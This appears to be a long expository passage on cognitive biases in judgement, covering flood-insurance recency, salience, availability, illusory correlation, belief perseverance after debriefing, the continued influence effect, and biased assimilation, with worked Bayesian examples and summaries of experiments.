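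Some increase in concern after a flood is justified. If a town has had one flood in 50 years, a homeowner might put the yearly risk at 2%. A flood the following year makes it two in 51, or 3.9%, and after ten more dry years it is two in 61, or 3.3%. A homeowner who used the whole record would still have about two thirds of their extra concern, while one who kept a running estimate with a learning rate of 0.3 would have less than 3% of it. Some discounting of old floods is reasonable because the risk may change over the decades, but a flood is still useful evidence after a few dry years.

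Gallagher (2014) found that the pattern best fitted people who update by Bayes' rule but forget past floods or don't know about all of them. Lack of access to the facts does not fully explain this because, as Gallagher points out, detailed risk maps already summarise the information. Even communities that had not flooded increased their insurance by a third as much if they were in the same television market as a flooded community.

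The figures are for whole communities, so they can't show that any particular homeowner forgot. Some who remembered the flood may have moved away and sold their houses to people who had never heard about it. In either case, fewer households are insured after a long period without a flood, even if the river is just as likely to flood.

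## Salience, or the excess weight of striking evidence

Some communities bought more flood insurance after floods elsewhere in their television market, presumably because people had seen the damage on the news. The floods were both recent and striking, and we can't tell from the insurance figures which mattered more. Salience is how much something draws attention compared with what surrounds it. It can affect a schema when someone first meets a case, because they notice some parts of it and miss others. It can also affect their later judgements, because striking cases come to mind first.

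Striking evidence sometimes deserves extra weight, as the smell of burning does in a kitchen. Researchers testing for bias therefore have to make something more noticeable without making it more informative.

### What people notice

In 1975 the psychologists Shelley Taylor and Susan Fiske varied how salient two actors were by changing where observers sat. The actors talked face to face. Some observers sat behind one actor, facing the other, and some sat at the side, where they could see both equally well. Everyone heard the same conversation, but observers who faced one actor thought that actor had done more to set its tone and direct it, while those at the side rated the two about equally.

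An observer who can see only one actor's face has more evidence about that actor. But the experimenters had chosen the seats, so an observer's view was no guide to who was leading the conversation. The observers seem to have made the mistake Fiedler describes, of interpreting a sample without allowing for how they got it.

Camera angles can have a similar effect. Daniel Lassiter and Audrey Irvine (1986) showed people a staged confession filmed from different positions. People thought the detective had put the least pressure on the suspect when the camera showed the suspect, and the most when it showed the detective. According to *Illusory causation* (2002), which reports four experiments, this happens because people's literal point of view affects how they initially perceive an event.

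Smith and Miller (1979), in *Salience and the Cognitive Mediation of Attribution*, tested whether careful thought would remove such effects. They gave 84 students sentences like "The turnips at dinner disgust Penny". Some students read the same sentence reworded to begin with Penny, which made her more salient. Further sentences gave real evidence about the cause, such as whether the turnips disgusted nearly everybody or only Penny. The students then rated how much the person and the object had each caused the situation. The difference between the two ratings could range from −10 to 10.

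Word order changed this difference by 0.7 points on average, and the evidence changed it by 6.8. Salience therefore had a real but small influence when people also had good evidence. Word order had about the same influence on students who answered at once as on students who first had to write down several possible explanations. In a second experiment, a delay before the questions increased the effect of salience. Smith and Miller concluded that salience affects both how people take in a sentence and how they later retrieve it from memory.

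### What comes to mind

People use availability, the ease with which examples come to mind, to judge how common something is. Tversky and Kahneman (1973) introduced the idea in *Availability* and began by showing that people can judge this ease very well. They showed 42 people sets of nine letters and gave them seven seconds to estimate how many words they could make from each set in two minutes. Across 16 sets, the average estimates correlated at 0.96 with the number of words people produced.

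Ease of recall is usually a good guide to frequency, because people meet common things more often and so remember them better. It misleads them when something other than frequency, such as fame, makes examples easy to recall. In one experiment, people heard a list of 39 names, 19 of them very famous and 20 less so. The famous names were all women and the others all men, or the reverse. Of the 99 people asked which sex had more names on the list, 80 wrongly chose the sex with the famous names. Other people, asked to recall the names, remembered an average of 12.3 of the famous ones and 8.4 of the others.

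In a better-known experiment, Tversky and Kahneman asked people whether each of five consonants appears more often as the first or third letter of a word. People can search their memory for words beginning with K much more easily than for words with K in third place. All five consonants are more common in third place, but 105 of 152 people chose first place for most of them. This is weaker evidence than it looks because Tversky and Kahneman picked the five from the only eight consonants that are more common in third place. A person who guessed "first" for every consonant in the alphabet would be right more often than not. Peter Sedlmeier, Ralph Hertwig and Gerd Gigerenzer (1998) used a wider range of letters, in German, and found that availability did not predict people's answers.

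Memory can also produce an unrepresentative sample. In an example from Tversky and Kahneman, a clinician wonders whether a depressed patient will attempt suicide. Patients who attempted it are easier to remember than depressed patients who didn't. If nearly all the suicidal patients the clinician remembers were severely depressed, the clinician may conclude that severe depression usually leads to suicide. Someone who learns about a cancer test from a drawer of records with too many cancer patients makes the same error, but here the biased sample comes from the clinician's own memory.

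### Tornadoes and asthma

Lichtenstein, Slovic and colleagues (1978), in *Judged Frequency of Lethal Events*, applied availability to the risks of everyday life. They asked 111 students and 77 members of the League of Women Voters which of two causes of death was more common in the United States, and by how much. The list covered 41 causes in 106 pairs. People usually got the order right when one cause was at least twice as common as the other, but they also made some large mistakes:

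| Pair | True ratio of deaths | What students thought |
|---|---|---|
| Stroke and all accidents | 1.85 strokes per accident | Accidents 25 times as common |
| Asthma and tornadoes | 21 asthma deaths per tornado death | Tornadoes more common |
| Car accidents and diabetes | 1.4 car deaths per diabetes death | Car accidents 356 times as common |

Lichtenstein and colleagues found that people overestimated rare causes of death in general and underestimated common ones. People also seemed to overestimate dramatic causes, such as murder and tornadoes, and underestimate quiet ones, such as asthma and diabetes. Newspapers had the same slant, reporting murder 9.6 times as often as suicide although murder was 23% less common.

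The second pattern, the overestimation of dramatic causes of death, became a standard example of availability, and textbooks often present it as proof that news coverage distorts people's sense of risk. Pachur (2024), in *The perception of dramatic risks*, was the first to test it statistically, using the original American study and later ones from Germany and Switzerland that had also measured media coverage and people's estimates. The media over-reported dramatic causes of death in all three countries, but people reliably overestimated them only in the American study. Together, the three studies favoured the conclusion that people's estimates had no such bias.

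Pachur compared the order in which people ranked the causes, so the analysis could have missed errors that left the order unchanged. The three samples were also small, with 45 to 85 people each. Still, the textbook claim now has little support. The analysis also suggests that people based their estimates more on deaths among people they knew than on deaths in the news. This would also be a form of availability, but it would take some account of where the examples came from. Deaths among a person's acquaintances may well be a more representative sample than deaths reported in a newspaper.

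### Ease against number

People recalled the famous names more easily and also recalled more of them, so the experiment can't show whether they relied on how easy recall felt or on the number of names they recalled. Norbert Schwarz and colleagues (1991) separated the two by asking some people for six examples of their own assertive behaviour, which was easy, and others for 12, which was hard. Those who listed 12 then rated themselves as less assertive than those who listed six, although they had given twice as much evidence.

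People asked for 12 examples might have run out of good ones and been unimpressed by the rest. To test this, Schwarz and colleagues played music and led people to blame it for any difficulty recalling examples. People who could blame the music judged themselves by the number of examples, and rated themselves as more assertive after recalling 12.

A later experiment from the same line of research asked students to recall childhood events. Of the 28 who recalled 12 events, 46% said they couldn't remember large parts of their childhood, compared with 19% of the 21 who recalled only four. The figure was 27% among those who recalled 12 after reading that most people find this difficult. The groups were small, but the pattern fits the explanation.

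Nearly everyone, assertive or not, finds it hard to think of 12 examples of their own assertive behavior. The difficulty therefore has a likelihood ratio close to 1 and should hardly change anyone's opinion of themselves. People go wrong by treating the difficulty as evidence about themselves when it mostly comes from the task.

The effect has held up fairly well. Evan Weingarten and Wesley Hutchinson (2018) combined 263 studies from 142 papers and found a medium-sized average effect, though they estimated that the tendency to publish positive results had inflated it by up to a third. People's ratings of how easy the task felt accounted for a third to a half of the effect, so something else probably contributes too, perhaps the weakness of the later examples.

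### Bad behaviour in small groups

David Hamilton and Robert Gifford (1976) proposed that salience could prejudice people against a minority even when the evidence was balanced. Their participants read 39 statements, each describing a good or bad act by a member of Group A or Group B. Unlike the clinicians who linked unusual eyes with suspicion, the participants had no reason to expect anything of either group. The table shows the acts they read about and the share of good behaviour they attributed to each group, as reported in *New Insights Into Cognitive Processes in Pseudocontingency Inference* (Bott, 2020).

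| | Good acts | Bad acts | True share good | Share people estimated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 18 | 8 | 69% | 66% |
| Group B | 9 | 4 | 69% | 56% |

Hamilton and Gifford attributed the result to distinctiveness. Members of Group B and bad acts were both rare in the list, so a bad act by a member of Group B stood out for two reasons. They proposed that people paid more attention to these four statements, remembered them better and overestimated how many there were. In a second experiment, good acts were rare instead, and people associated the smaller group with good behaviour. This fits the explanation and shows that the participants weren't simply hostile to small groups.

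Costello and Watts (2019), in *The Rationality of Illusory Correlation*, argue that no special attention or memory is needed, because a careful reasoner would also rate the groups differently. Someone who has seen two good acts from one group and 20 from another, and no bad ones from either, shouldn't be equally sure that both groups always behave well. If every possible share of good behaviour seemed equally likely beforehand (a uniform prior), the best estimate after seeing k good acts out of n is:

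(k + 1) / (n + 2)

This is called the rule of succession. It works as if the person had already seen one good act and one bad one from each group, which pulls every estimate towards 50%. The pull is stronger when the sample is small:

Group A: (18 + 1) / (26 + 2) = 67.9%

Group B: (9 + 1) / (13 + 2) = 66.7%

The expected gap is in the right direction but is only 1.2 percentage points, while people's estimates were ten points apart. Costello and Watts suggest that people also forget some of the statements at random, which makes both samples smaller. But even if people forget four fifths of the statements, the expected estimates are about 63% and 60%, which leaves most of the ten-point gap unexplained.

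The argument also depends on the prior. Someone who starts out believing that about 85% of what people do is good should move their estimates towards 85%, and therefore rate the smaller group slightly higher. The rule applies only to questions about the groups as a whole. If the question is what share of the statements about each group described something bad, the correct answer is the same for both.

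### Testing the explanations

The distinctiveness explanation predicts that people will remember the rarest combination better. Early experiments seemed to support this, since people recalled more of Group B's bad acts and matched them to the group faster. But someone who has already decided that Group B behaves badly will guess "Group B" whenever they see a bad act and can't remember who did it, and that guess will often be right.

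To separate memory from guessing, researchers mix old statements with new ones and ask people which they have seen and which group each described. Bott explains a model for analysing the answers, in which the chance of correctly assigning an old statement to its group is:

D × d + D × (1 − d) × g + (1 − D) × b × g

D is the probability that people recognise a statement, and d is the probability that they then remember which group it described. If they don't recognise it, they guess that they have seen it before with probability b. Whenever they don't remember the group, they guess the right one with probability g. Suppose D is 0.7, d is 0.4 and b is 0.5 for both groups, and people who are guessing attribute 60% of bad acts to Group B, so that g is 0.6 for Group B's bad acts and 0.4 for Group A's. They will correctly assign 62% of Group B's bad acts but only 51% of Group A's, although they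 remember both equally well.

Researchers who used this method found that people remembered the rare combination no better than the others. But when people guessed, they attributed good acts to the group they thought better of and bad acts to the other.

Other experiments count against both explanations. In one design that Bott used, the larger group in a town performed 12 good acts and six bad ones, while the smaller group performed six good acts and no bad ones, so there was no bad act by the smaller group to notice or remember. The rule of succession gives 65% for the larger group and 87.5% for the smaller, so a cautious reasoner should prefer the smaller group, but people tend to prefer the larger one. In other studies, people have put the smaller group's share of good behaviour below 50% when the true share was well above it. The rule can't produce such estimates because it never moves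 an estimate past 50%.

A pseudocontingency, the error people made about the two bags of coloured balls, fits these results better. People notice that most statements are about Group A and that most acts are good, so they associate Group A with good acts. Eder, Fiedler and Hamm-Eder (2011) told people only that one group was larger, then asked them to guess which group had performed each act. People associated the larger group with the more common kind of behaviour even when they never learned whether their guesses were right.

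This can also be a reasonable inference for someone who remembers only the totals. Hamilton and Gifford's participants read 26 statements about Group A and 13 about Group B, and 27 of the 39 acts were good. The good acts could be divided between the groups in 13 ways. Group A has the higher proportion of good acts in eight of them, Group B has the higher proportion in four, and the proportions are equal in one. Someone who considered all 13 equally likely would expect 77% of Group A's acts and 54% of Group B's to be good.

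Bott, Kellen and Klauer (2021) developed a fuller version of this calculation, which updates a prior using only the totals. According to Bott, it reproduced the main patterns in 43 published experimental conditions, including estimates below 50%. But the participants had seen which group did what, so the calculation justifies their conclusion only if they had forgotten.

Salience may still play some part. Sanbonmatsu, Sherman and Hamilton (1987) found in *Illusory Correlation in the Perception of Individuals and Groups* that drawing attention to one group made people associate it more with the rare kind of behaviour. When they drew attention to an individual instead, people associated that person more with the common kind. So noticing a group can change what people think of it, but it doesn't seem necessary for the original result.

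### Extreme outcomes

Experience can also lead people to overweight outcomes that aren't rare. Christopher Madan, Elliot Ludvig and Marcia Spetch (2014) had people choose repeatedly between a fixed payoff and a gamble that was equally likely to pay more or less than that amount. They proposed that people remember the best and worst outcomes of the whole session too well, and so give them too much weight.

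Madan and colleagues found that people took more risks for relative gains than for relative losses, as they would if they gave extreme outcomes too much weight. Suppose people sometimes choose between a sure gain of 20 points and an even chance of 40 or nothing, and at other times between a sure loss of 20 and an even chance of losing 40 or nothing. Someone who treats the extremes, +40 and −40, as if each had a 60% chance will value the first gamble at 24 points and take it, and will value the second at −24 and refuse it. In later memory tests, people tended to name the extreme outcome first and to overestimate how often it had happened. Those with a stronger memory bias also showed more of the risk-taking pattern in their choices.

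These gambles paid each outcome half the time, so people saw plenty of examples of both. The error therefore differs from the one in Haifa, where students underweighted rare outcomes partly because they stopped drawing before seeing any. If a rare outcome is also extreme, the two errors can offset each other.

### Whether overweighting extremes is efficient

Falk Lieder, Thomas Griffiths and Ming Hsu (2018) argue that a mind with little time should think about extreme outcomes more often than they happen. They assume that people evaluate a choice by imagining a few of its possible outcomes. If people imagine each outcome as often as it really occurs, they will usually overlook a rare disaster. Lieder and colleagues propose that people should instead imagine outcome o with a probability roughly proportional to:

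p(o) × |u(o) − ū|

Here p(o) is the outcome's true probability, u(o) is its value and ū is the average value of the choice. The vertical bars mean that only the size of the difference matters, so very good and very bad outcomes both come to mind more often.

A gamble that wins 1 point 99% of the time and loses 1,000 points the other 1% has an average value of −9.01 points, so a sensible person should refuse it. Someone who imagines ten outcomes at their true rates has a 90% chance of never imagining the loss, and will then accept. The formula multiplies each outcome's probability by its distance from the average, which gives 0.99 × 10.01 for the win and 0.01 × 990.99 for the loss. These weights are equal, so the person imagines each outcome half the time, and the chance of imagining ten outcomes without a loss falls to one in 1,024.

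The person then has to correct for having thought about the loss too often, by counting each imagined outcome in proportion to its true probability divided by the probability of imagining it. This is 0.99/0.5 = 1.98 for a win and 0.01/0.5 = 0.02 for a loss. With five of each, the estimated value is:

(5 × 1.98 × 1 − 5 × 0.02 × 1,000) / (5 × 1.98 + 5 × 0.02) = −9.01

Even if only one of the ten imagined outcomes is the loss, the estimate is slightly below zero and the person refuses. But if the person judges how common the loss is by how often it came to mind, they will say 50% when the truth is 1%. On this account, a habit that improves decisions also produces false beliefs about frequency.

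The correction requires at least a rough idea of the true probability, which people often lack. Someone who refuses to fly because they overestimate the chance of a crash, having found crashes easy to call to mind, has given crashes extra attention without making the correction. So the argument explains why a good decision-maker might think about extremes so much, but not every resulting fear is reasonable.

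### Beliefs built from similar memories

The economist Pedro Bordalo and colleagues have used research on memory to build a more general account of such errors. In *Memory and Probability* (2023), a question acts as a cue, and people recall experiences that resemble it. Experiences that belong to other possibilities can also come to mind and get in the way, which psychologists call interference. The chance of recalling experience e when considering hypothesis H is:

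S(e, H) / Σ S(e′, H)

S measures how similar an experience is to the hypothesis, and the sum covers every experience in memory. People do this for each hypothesis and judge the one that brings back more of its own examples to be more likely.

Suppose someone remembers hearing of 100 deaths, five from floods and 95 from various other causes. The flood deaths are very similar to one another (a similarity of 1), the other deaths are less similar to one another (0.3), and flood deaths have little in common with the rest (0.1). When the person thinks about floods, flood deaths make up 5/(5 + 95 × 0.1), or 34%, of what comes to mind. When they think about other causes, deaths from those causes make up (95 × 0.3)/(95 × 0.3 + 5 × 0.1), or 98%. Their estimate of the share of deaths caused by floods is then 0.34/(0.34 + 0.98), or about 26%, more than five times the true share of 5%.

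The person in this example overestimates deaths from floods because the question mentions floods and these deaths resemble one another, even though they are no more dramatic than other deaths. This could explain why Lichtenstein and colleagues' participants overestimated rare causes of death, since each question mentioned a particular cause. It would also mean that people neglect a risk when no question brings it to mind.

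Bordalo and colleagues tested interference in *Memory and Representativeness* (2021), using two groups of images in different colours. When they made a colour less common in one group, people recalled it as more common in the other, although the images in that other group had not changed. Someone who counted the images, or forgot some at random, would not make this mistake. Interference explains it, because fewer images of that colour in the first group were competing for recall.

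Laboratory images are easy to sort by colour, but there is no agreed measure of how similar a flood is to a heart attack. The similarity figures above are invented, and different ones would give a different answer. When researchers apply the model to real risks, they need to measure similarity separately from the beliefs they want to explain, or the model could fit almost anything.

### Weak effects of vividness

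Shelley Taylor and Suzanne Thompson reviewed the experiments on vividness in 1982 and found little evidence that a message with colourful language or pictures persuades people more than a dull one with the same content. One exception was that individual case histories often influenced people more than statistics did. But case histories differ from statistics in more than vividness, since they are also easier to follow and may suggest a cause.

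Rebecca Collins, Taylor and colleagues (1988) found that people expected colourful messages to be more persuasive, although such messages did not change their own opinions any more than plain ones. This expectation may be one reason the idea persisted after so many experiments failed to support it.

Taylor and Thompson suggested that vivid information has an effect only when it competes with other information for attention. In most of the experiments, people had to read a single message, so they paid attention to it whether or not it was vivid. Taylor and Fiske's observers, by contrast, watched two people from a seat that gave them a better view of one.

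## How beliefs outlast the evidence they came from

In belief perseverance, people go on believing what a case that impressed them taught them, even after learning that it deserves no weight. For example, someone may still believe what they concluded from a newspaper story after the paper withdraws it, or from a friend's anecdote after the friend admits to making it up.

Outside the laboratory, it is hard to tell whether people who keep a belief after its evidence is challenged are being unreasonable. Anderson and colleagues point out that most challenges only weaken the case for a belief, and nobody can say exactly how much the believer should change their mind. The answer is much clearer if all the evidence behind a belief turns out to be fictitious, because the believer should then go back to what they thought before.

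Suppose someone thinks a claim is as likely as not, then reads two cases that are together three times as probable if the claim is true as if it is false. Their odds rise from 1 to 3, a probability of 75%. They then learn that somebody invented the cases and would have done so whether or not the claim was true. The cases were therefore equally probable either way (a likelihood ratio of 1), so the probability should return to 50%. If it falls only to 65%, the extra 15 points are an error, unless the person has learned something else in the meantime.

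Ross, Lepper and Hubbard (1975), in *Perseverance in self-perception and social perception*, tested whether people's opinions of their own abilities outlast the evidence for them. In two experiments, 60 female high school students and 144 female undergraduates tried to tell real suicide notes from fake ones. The experimenters decided at random who would hear that they had done well and who would hear that they had done badly, then explained this to half of the participants before asking them to rate themselves. The feedback still strongly influenced how these participants rated their ability and how well they expected to do in future.

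In the second experiment, observers who watched the task and overheard the explanation also kept their impressions of the participants. The observers had no reason to feel flattered or hurt by the results, so pride can't fully explain the effect.

### Two invented firefighters

Anderson and colleagues tested whether a general theory would survive in the same way, even if it rested on very little evidence. They recruited 70 Stanford undergraduates, and 60 of them read about two firefighters, one successful and one unsuccessful. Each firefighter had answered five questions by choosing between a risky and a cautious course of action. The successful firefighter preferred risks in one version and caution in the other. The students looked for a relationship between risk-taking and success and wrote a page explaining it.

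Forty of these students then learned that the experimenters had made up the crucial information, had assigned the versions at random, and didn't know the true relationship. Afterwards, all 70 students estimated, as percentages, how often successful and unsuccessful firefighters would choose the risky option. The main measure was the first percentage minus the second, which could range from −100 to 100. A positive number means that the student expected successful firefighters to take more risks.

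| Experiment 1 | Cases suggested that risk-taking helps | Cases suggested that it hurts |
|---|---|---|
| Believed the cases (10 students each) | 51.8 | −14.2 |
| Learned that the cases were invented (20 each) | 36.0 | −1.3 |

The invented cases had moved the two groups 66 points apart, and 37 points of that gap remained after the debriefing. Each person read a randomly assigned version, so without the cases the groups should have given similar answers.

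Ten students who never saw any evidence about the relationship averaged 25.5, which means they expected risk-taking to help somewhat. On this scale, the debriefed students who had read that risk-taking hurts ended up thinking it made almost no difference, so they no longer believed what they had read. They would probably have thought risk-taking useful if they had read nothing. This comparison is less reliable than the one between the two debriefed groups, because ten people are too few to give a precise baseline.

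The second experiment tested whether writing an explanation mattered. Sixty students formed six groups of ten, and only two of the groups wrote one.

| Experiment 2 | Cases suggested that risk-taking helps | Cases suggested that it hurts | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Believed the cases, no explanation | 54.0 | −57.4 | 111.4 |
| Wrote an explanation, then learned that the cases were invented | 39.0 | −35.3 | 74.3 |
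| No explanation, then learned that the cases were invented | 39.5 | −14.0 | 53.5 |

Nearly half the gap remained even among students who had not written an explanation, and about two thirds among those who had. On this scale, however, writing an explanation made a difference only to students who had read that risk-taking hurts, and the effect was not statistically significant. It was significant when Anderson and colleagues combined the scale with two other measures. On one of these, which asked how firefighters would answer five new questions, the gap was 67.6 with an explanation and 36.0 without.

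The students seem to have understood and believed the debriefing. When the experimenters questioned them at the end, all of them could describe it accurately and none expressed suspicion. Several worried that the other version of the experiment would fail. One, who had read that risk-taking helps, warned that "it will be impossible to convince anybody that the true relationship is negative".

Alternatively, the students may have wanted to appear consistent, since they had said what relationship they saw in the cases before they learned the truth. But Anderson and Ross had already found the same effect with these materials without asking people what relationship they saw.

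### Repeating the experiment

Half a century of similar work has mostly found that some of the false belief remains. Siebert and Siebert (2023), in *Effective mitigation of the belief perseverance bias after the retraction of misinformation*, repeated the firefighter question with 366 people, most of them in Britain. Everyone read an invented study and two invented cases suggesting that risk-taking helps. On a scale from 1 to 7, where 4 means no relationship, their average opinion rose from 4.26 to 5.55. It fell only to 5.10 after they learned the study had never taken place, so about 65% of the change remained.

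*Enhancing misinformation correction* (2024) reports a similar experiment on an everyday question. 876 people read an invented article claiming that companies do better when their employees work remotely. Their average agreement with the claim rose from 4.08 to 4.82, then fell to 4.62 after the article was retracted. The initial change was smaller in this experiment, but about 73% of it remained.

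The first of these studies classed 68.5% of its participants as persevering and the second classed 42%, but the figures are not comparable because the thresholds differed. Participants in the first study only had to end up 0.2 points above their original opinion, compared with 0.5 points in the second. Each measurement used different questions, so the lower threshold probably also included some people whose answers had only varied by chance. The averages are better evidence because random variation should cancel out in them.

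Perseverance may depend on how soon people have to answer. In Wright, Johnson and colleagues' *The impact of group discussion on the theory-perseverance bias* (1996), Canadian students read one of the two firefighter stories and then learned that it was fictitious. Students who gave their opinion immediately were still biased, but those who first had seven minutes to think, or to discuss the question in a group, were not.

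Time alone probably doesn't remove the bias. In Siebert and Siebert's study, 65 people who had persevered in their belief filled in an unrelated questionnaire after the retraction, and their average opinion hardly changed (5.27 before and 5.25 after). Wright's students, by contrast, could spend their seven minutes thinking about firefighters, which may have let them think of opposing reasons.

These results also have practical importance for psychologists, because many experiments involve deceiving people. Greenspan and Loftus (2022) conclude from early research that standard debriefings generally fail to correct the effects of such deception completely. *Debriefing works* reports a successful debriefing after a study of fake news, but warns that a general debriefing is typically not enough. Researchers need to debunk the specific false claims that participants saw, and fewer than a quarter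 of recent papers on misinformation reported doing so.

### How an explanation takes over from the data

Anderson and colleagues argue that people explain what they observe, and that the explanation then no longer depends on the observation. In their example, a scientist learns of fossils suggesting that early humans lived in a certain region and works out why the region would have suited them. If the fossils turn out to be fakes, those reasons still make it seem likely that early humans lived there.

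The students easily found reasons for either conclusion. Those who read that risk-taking helps firefighters often described a brave firefighter who saves people from a burning building while a timid colleague stands by. Those who read that it hurts them described one who weighs the dangers before acting while a reckless colleague rushes in. Both stories are plausible even without the two invented cases.

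Some students in the first experiment misunderstood the instructions and merely pointed out that the successful firefighter had made riskier (or more cautious) choices. Their beliefs persisted less than those of students who gave a general reason, although both groups had spent time writing about the cases. The difference in the second experiment was in the same direction but not statistically significant, perhaps because only 20 students wrote explanations.

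Suppose a student starts with even odds that risk-taking helps, and reading the cases multiplies those odds by 3. The student then thinks of the brave firefighter, finds the story convincing, and doubles the odds to 6 to 1, or a probability of 86%. On learning that the cases were invented, the student removes the factor of 3 but keeps the factor of 2, and so remains 67% sure. A student who read the other version and did the same would be 67% sure of the opposite.

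Anderson and colleagues accept that keeping a belief after its original evidence has been discredited need not always be a mistake. Trying to explain even a fictitious case may lead someone to notice a real causal mechanism or remember genuine evidence they had neglected. For example, someone who has thought about burning buildings for the first time may have learned something about firefighting.

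But risk-taking can't both help more and help less than the students first supposed. Each group had looked for reasons on only one side, so the reasons they thought of were an unrepresentative sample. The students learned in the debriefing that the side they were asked to explain had been chosen at random. They should then have asked whether the opposite result would have been just as easy to explain. If so, finding an explanation had a likelihood ratio close to 1, much like the difficulty of recalling 12 examples of one's own assertiveness.

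### Corrected news

Psychologists have studied a similar problem in news reports, called the continued influence effect, in which people still rely on information after understanding its retraction. The belief perseverance experiments usually test beliefs about a general relationship, such as the one between risk-taking and success, while continued influence experiments typically test beliefs about what happened in a particular event.

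In one standard story, a waterworks shuts down because of dead fish in the river. The story first says that a pharmaceutical company dumped toxic waste there, then says that there is no evidence of this and that the company met all required standards. Many readers still tend to agree that the company should take responsibility.

One of the two main explanations, the model-updating account, is that readers build a mental picture of the event, called a situation model, and don't fully revise it after the correction. Removing the company from that picture would leave the dead fish unexplained. This fits the finding that a retraction works better when it supplies another cause, though even then the retracted claim often still has some influence.

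According to the retrieval-failure account, readers store both the accusation and the correction. The accusation later comes to mind automatically, while recalling the correction takes effort and sometimes fails. This fits the finding that the effect is stronger when the original claim is more familiar and when people remember the retraction less well. The two accounts are compatible, because a reader could revise their picture incompletely and also forget part of the correction.

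Schaper and Bayen (2026), in *The continued influence effect and situation models*, looked for a case where the accounts make different predictions. They gave the waterworks story to 435 people. The accuser and the person who made the retraction were each either a journalist with a good record or a blogger with a bad one. Some participants read about each source just before its statement. Others saw only a name at first, and read about the source after they had read the statement and answered questions about it.

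These questions, such as how dangerous the water would be to drink and what legal consequences might follow, measured the situation model. Participants answered them after the accusation and again after the retraction. They then spent 45 minutes on other tasks, such as checking sums and reading *The Great Gatsby*, before saying how far they agreed with six statements that fitted the accusation.

If the problem is only in retrieval, a source's reputation should matter as long as people know it by the final test. If the problem is in the situation model, reputation should matter only to people who knew it while building the model. The table shows, in standard deviations, how much a credible source changed final agreement with the accusation compared with an unreliable one.

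| When participants learned about the sources | Credible accuser | Credible retractor |
|---|---|---|
| Before each statement | +0.70 | −0.64 |
| After each statement | +0.06 | −0.10 |

The figures in the second row are too small to distinguish from zero, as the model-updating account predicts. People's answers just after the retraction also predicted their final judgements, no matter when they had learned about the sources.

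One weakness is that participants who read about the sources late may have forgotten them. Hey and colleagues consider this unlikely but can't rule it out. They asked everyone to rate the sources' credibility, and people rated the journalists higher, but the descriptions were on the screen at the time, so the ratings don't show whether participants remembered the sources.

The model-updating account alone doesn't explain other results. Among people who knew the sources beforehand, the picture they had formed before the retraction predicted their final answers about as well as the revised picture did. Hey and colleagues suggest that people kept the old picture in memory alongside the new one and consulted both. The retractor's credibility also had some influence that the revised picture didn't explain.

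It is less clear what these readers should have believed than it was in the firefighter experiments, where the experimenters themselves admitted they had made the firefighters up. In the waterworks story, one person accuses the company and another denies it, so readers have to decide whom to trust. It is sensible to believe an unreliable blogger's denial less than a journalist's. Even a perfect retraction only returns readers to what they believed before the accusation, which might include some suspicion of a factory beside a river full of dead fish.

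It should have made no difference when readers learned about the source, though, because a claim from an unreliable blogger is equally weak evidence whether they learn about the blogger before or after reading the claim. Readers who didn't yet know the source believed the accusation about as much as those who knew it came from a credible journalist, and they seem not to have believed it any less after learning that the source was unreliable.

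### Mixed evidence on capital punishment

People can also protect a belief by judging contrary evidence more harshly than supporting evidence, which psychologists call biased assimilation. In the classic demonstration, *Biased assimilation and attitude polarization* (1979), Lord, Ross and Lepper showed each participant, who either supported or opposed the death penalty, two studies of whether it deters crime. One study seemed to confirm the participant's view and the other seemed to contradict it.

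Supporters and opponents of the death penalty both found the study that agreed with them more convincing, and its methods better. By the end, supporters said on average that they were more in favour of the death penalty than before, and opponents said that they were more against it. The mixed evidence appeared to have driven the two sides further apart.

The finding about the ratings is stronger than the one about polarisation, because Lord and colleagues measured polarisation by asking people how much their views had changed, and people may not be able to observe this accurately. A supporter who has just criticised one study and praised another might say "I'm more in favour now" to express where they stand. A safer method is to ask people for their opinion before and after they see the evidence, and to compare people randomly assigned different evidence.

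In *Does Counter-Attitudinal Information Cause Backlash?*, Guess and Coppock (2018) tested for backlash, which they defined as a change of opinion in the opposite direction to the evidence. They ran three experiments, on gun control, the minimum wage and capital punishment, and found no sign of backlash in any group they examined. The gun control experiment was a hard test because they ran it on a representative sample of 2,122 Americans shortly after a mass shooting in Orlando.

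*Errata on Guess and Coppock (2020)* gives corrected results for capital punishment, based on 686 people. Compared with reading two studies against the death penalty, reading two in favour raised support by 0.68 points among supporters and 0.23 among opponents. Both groups shifted in the direction of the evidence, but the shift among opponents was so small that it could easily be due to chance.

The results for the minimum wage were clearer. Information in favour of raising it increased support by 0.86 points among opponents and 0.29 points among supporters. Information against raising it reduced support by 0.56 points among supporters and hardly affected opponents. People therefore changed their views most when the information contradicted them, perhaps because they had more room to move in that direction.

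Backlash was also rare in other research. Nyhan and Reifler reported in 2010 that some corrections of political claims had strengthened the false belief, but Guess and Coppock describe a later project that repeated the design on 36 issues and found this effect on only one. *Confronting Core Issues* cites further work showing that people usually move towards the facts, but notes that researchers have concentrated on prominent issues and widely shared falsehoods. Participants may not care much about these issues, even if they are in the news. Guess and Coppock also acknowledge that averages can hide a few people who move away from the facts.

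Biased assimilation doesn't require backlash, however. Two readers can end up further apart even when each study moves both of them in the direction it supports. Suppose each study should have a likelihood ratio of 3, and both sides accept that figure for the study they like but cut it to 1.5 for the one they dislike. A supporter who is 70% sure that the death penalty deters crime has odds of 7/3. The favourable study multiplies these by 3 and the unfavourable one divides them by 1.5, so the supporter ends at 82%. An opponent who starts at 30% ends at 18%.

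The lack of backlash to one-sided evidence doesn't by itself refute Lord and colleagues. But the corrected estimates for capital punishment can be used to predict the response to mixed evidence, assuming the studies' effects add together. Among supporters, one study against the death penalty lowered support by 0.326 points, and one in favour raised it by only 0.015, so together they would lower it by about 0.31. Among opponents, the same pair would raise support by about 0.03, so the two sides would end up slightly closer together.

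### Whether both sides can be reasonable

A person who distrusts a surprising study is not necessarily biased. If a stranger's thermometer shows 45°C on a snowy day, the sensible conclusion is that the thermometer is broken. Noor and Yang (2026), in *Belief Updating Without Complete Trust*, show that someone who follows Bayes' rule but doubts their source can display a form of confirmation bias. Such a person works out the probability of a finding as:

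τ × σ + (1 − τ) × ρ

Here τ is the person's trust in the source, σ is the probability of the finding if the source is as accurate as it claims, and ρ is its probability if it isn't.

Suppose a reader is 90% sure that the death penalty deters crime. They think half of all studies are sound and reach the right answer 80% of the time, while the rest are no better than a coin toss. For this reader, a sound study has a 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 74% chance of finding deterrence, and an unsound one has a 50% chance. If a study does find deterrence, the chance that it is sound rises from 50% to 0.74/(0.74 + 0.50), or 60%. If it finds none, the chance falls to 0.26/(0.26 + 0.50), or 34%.

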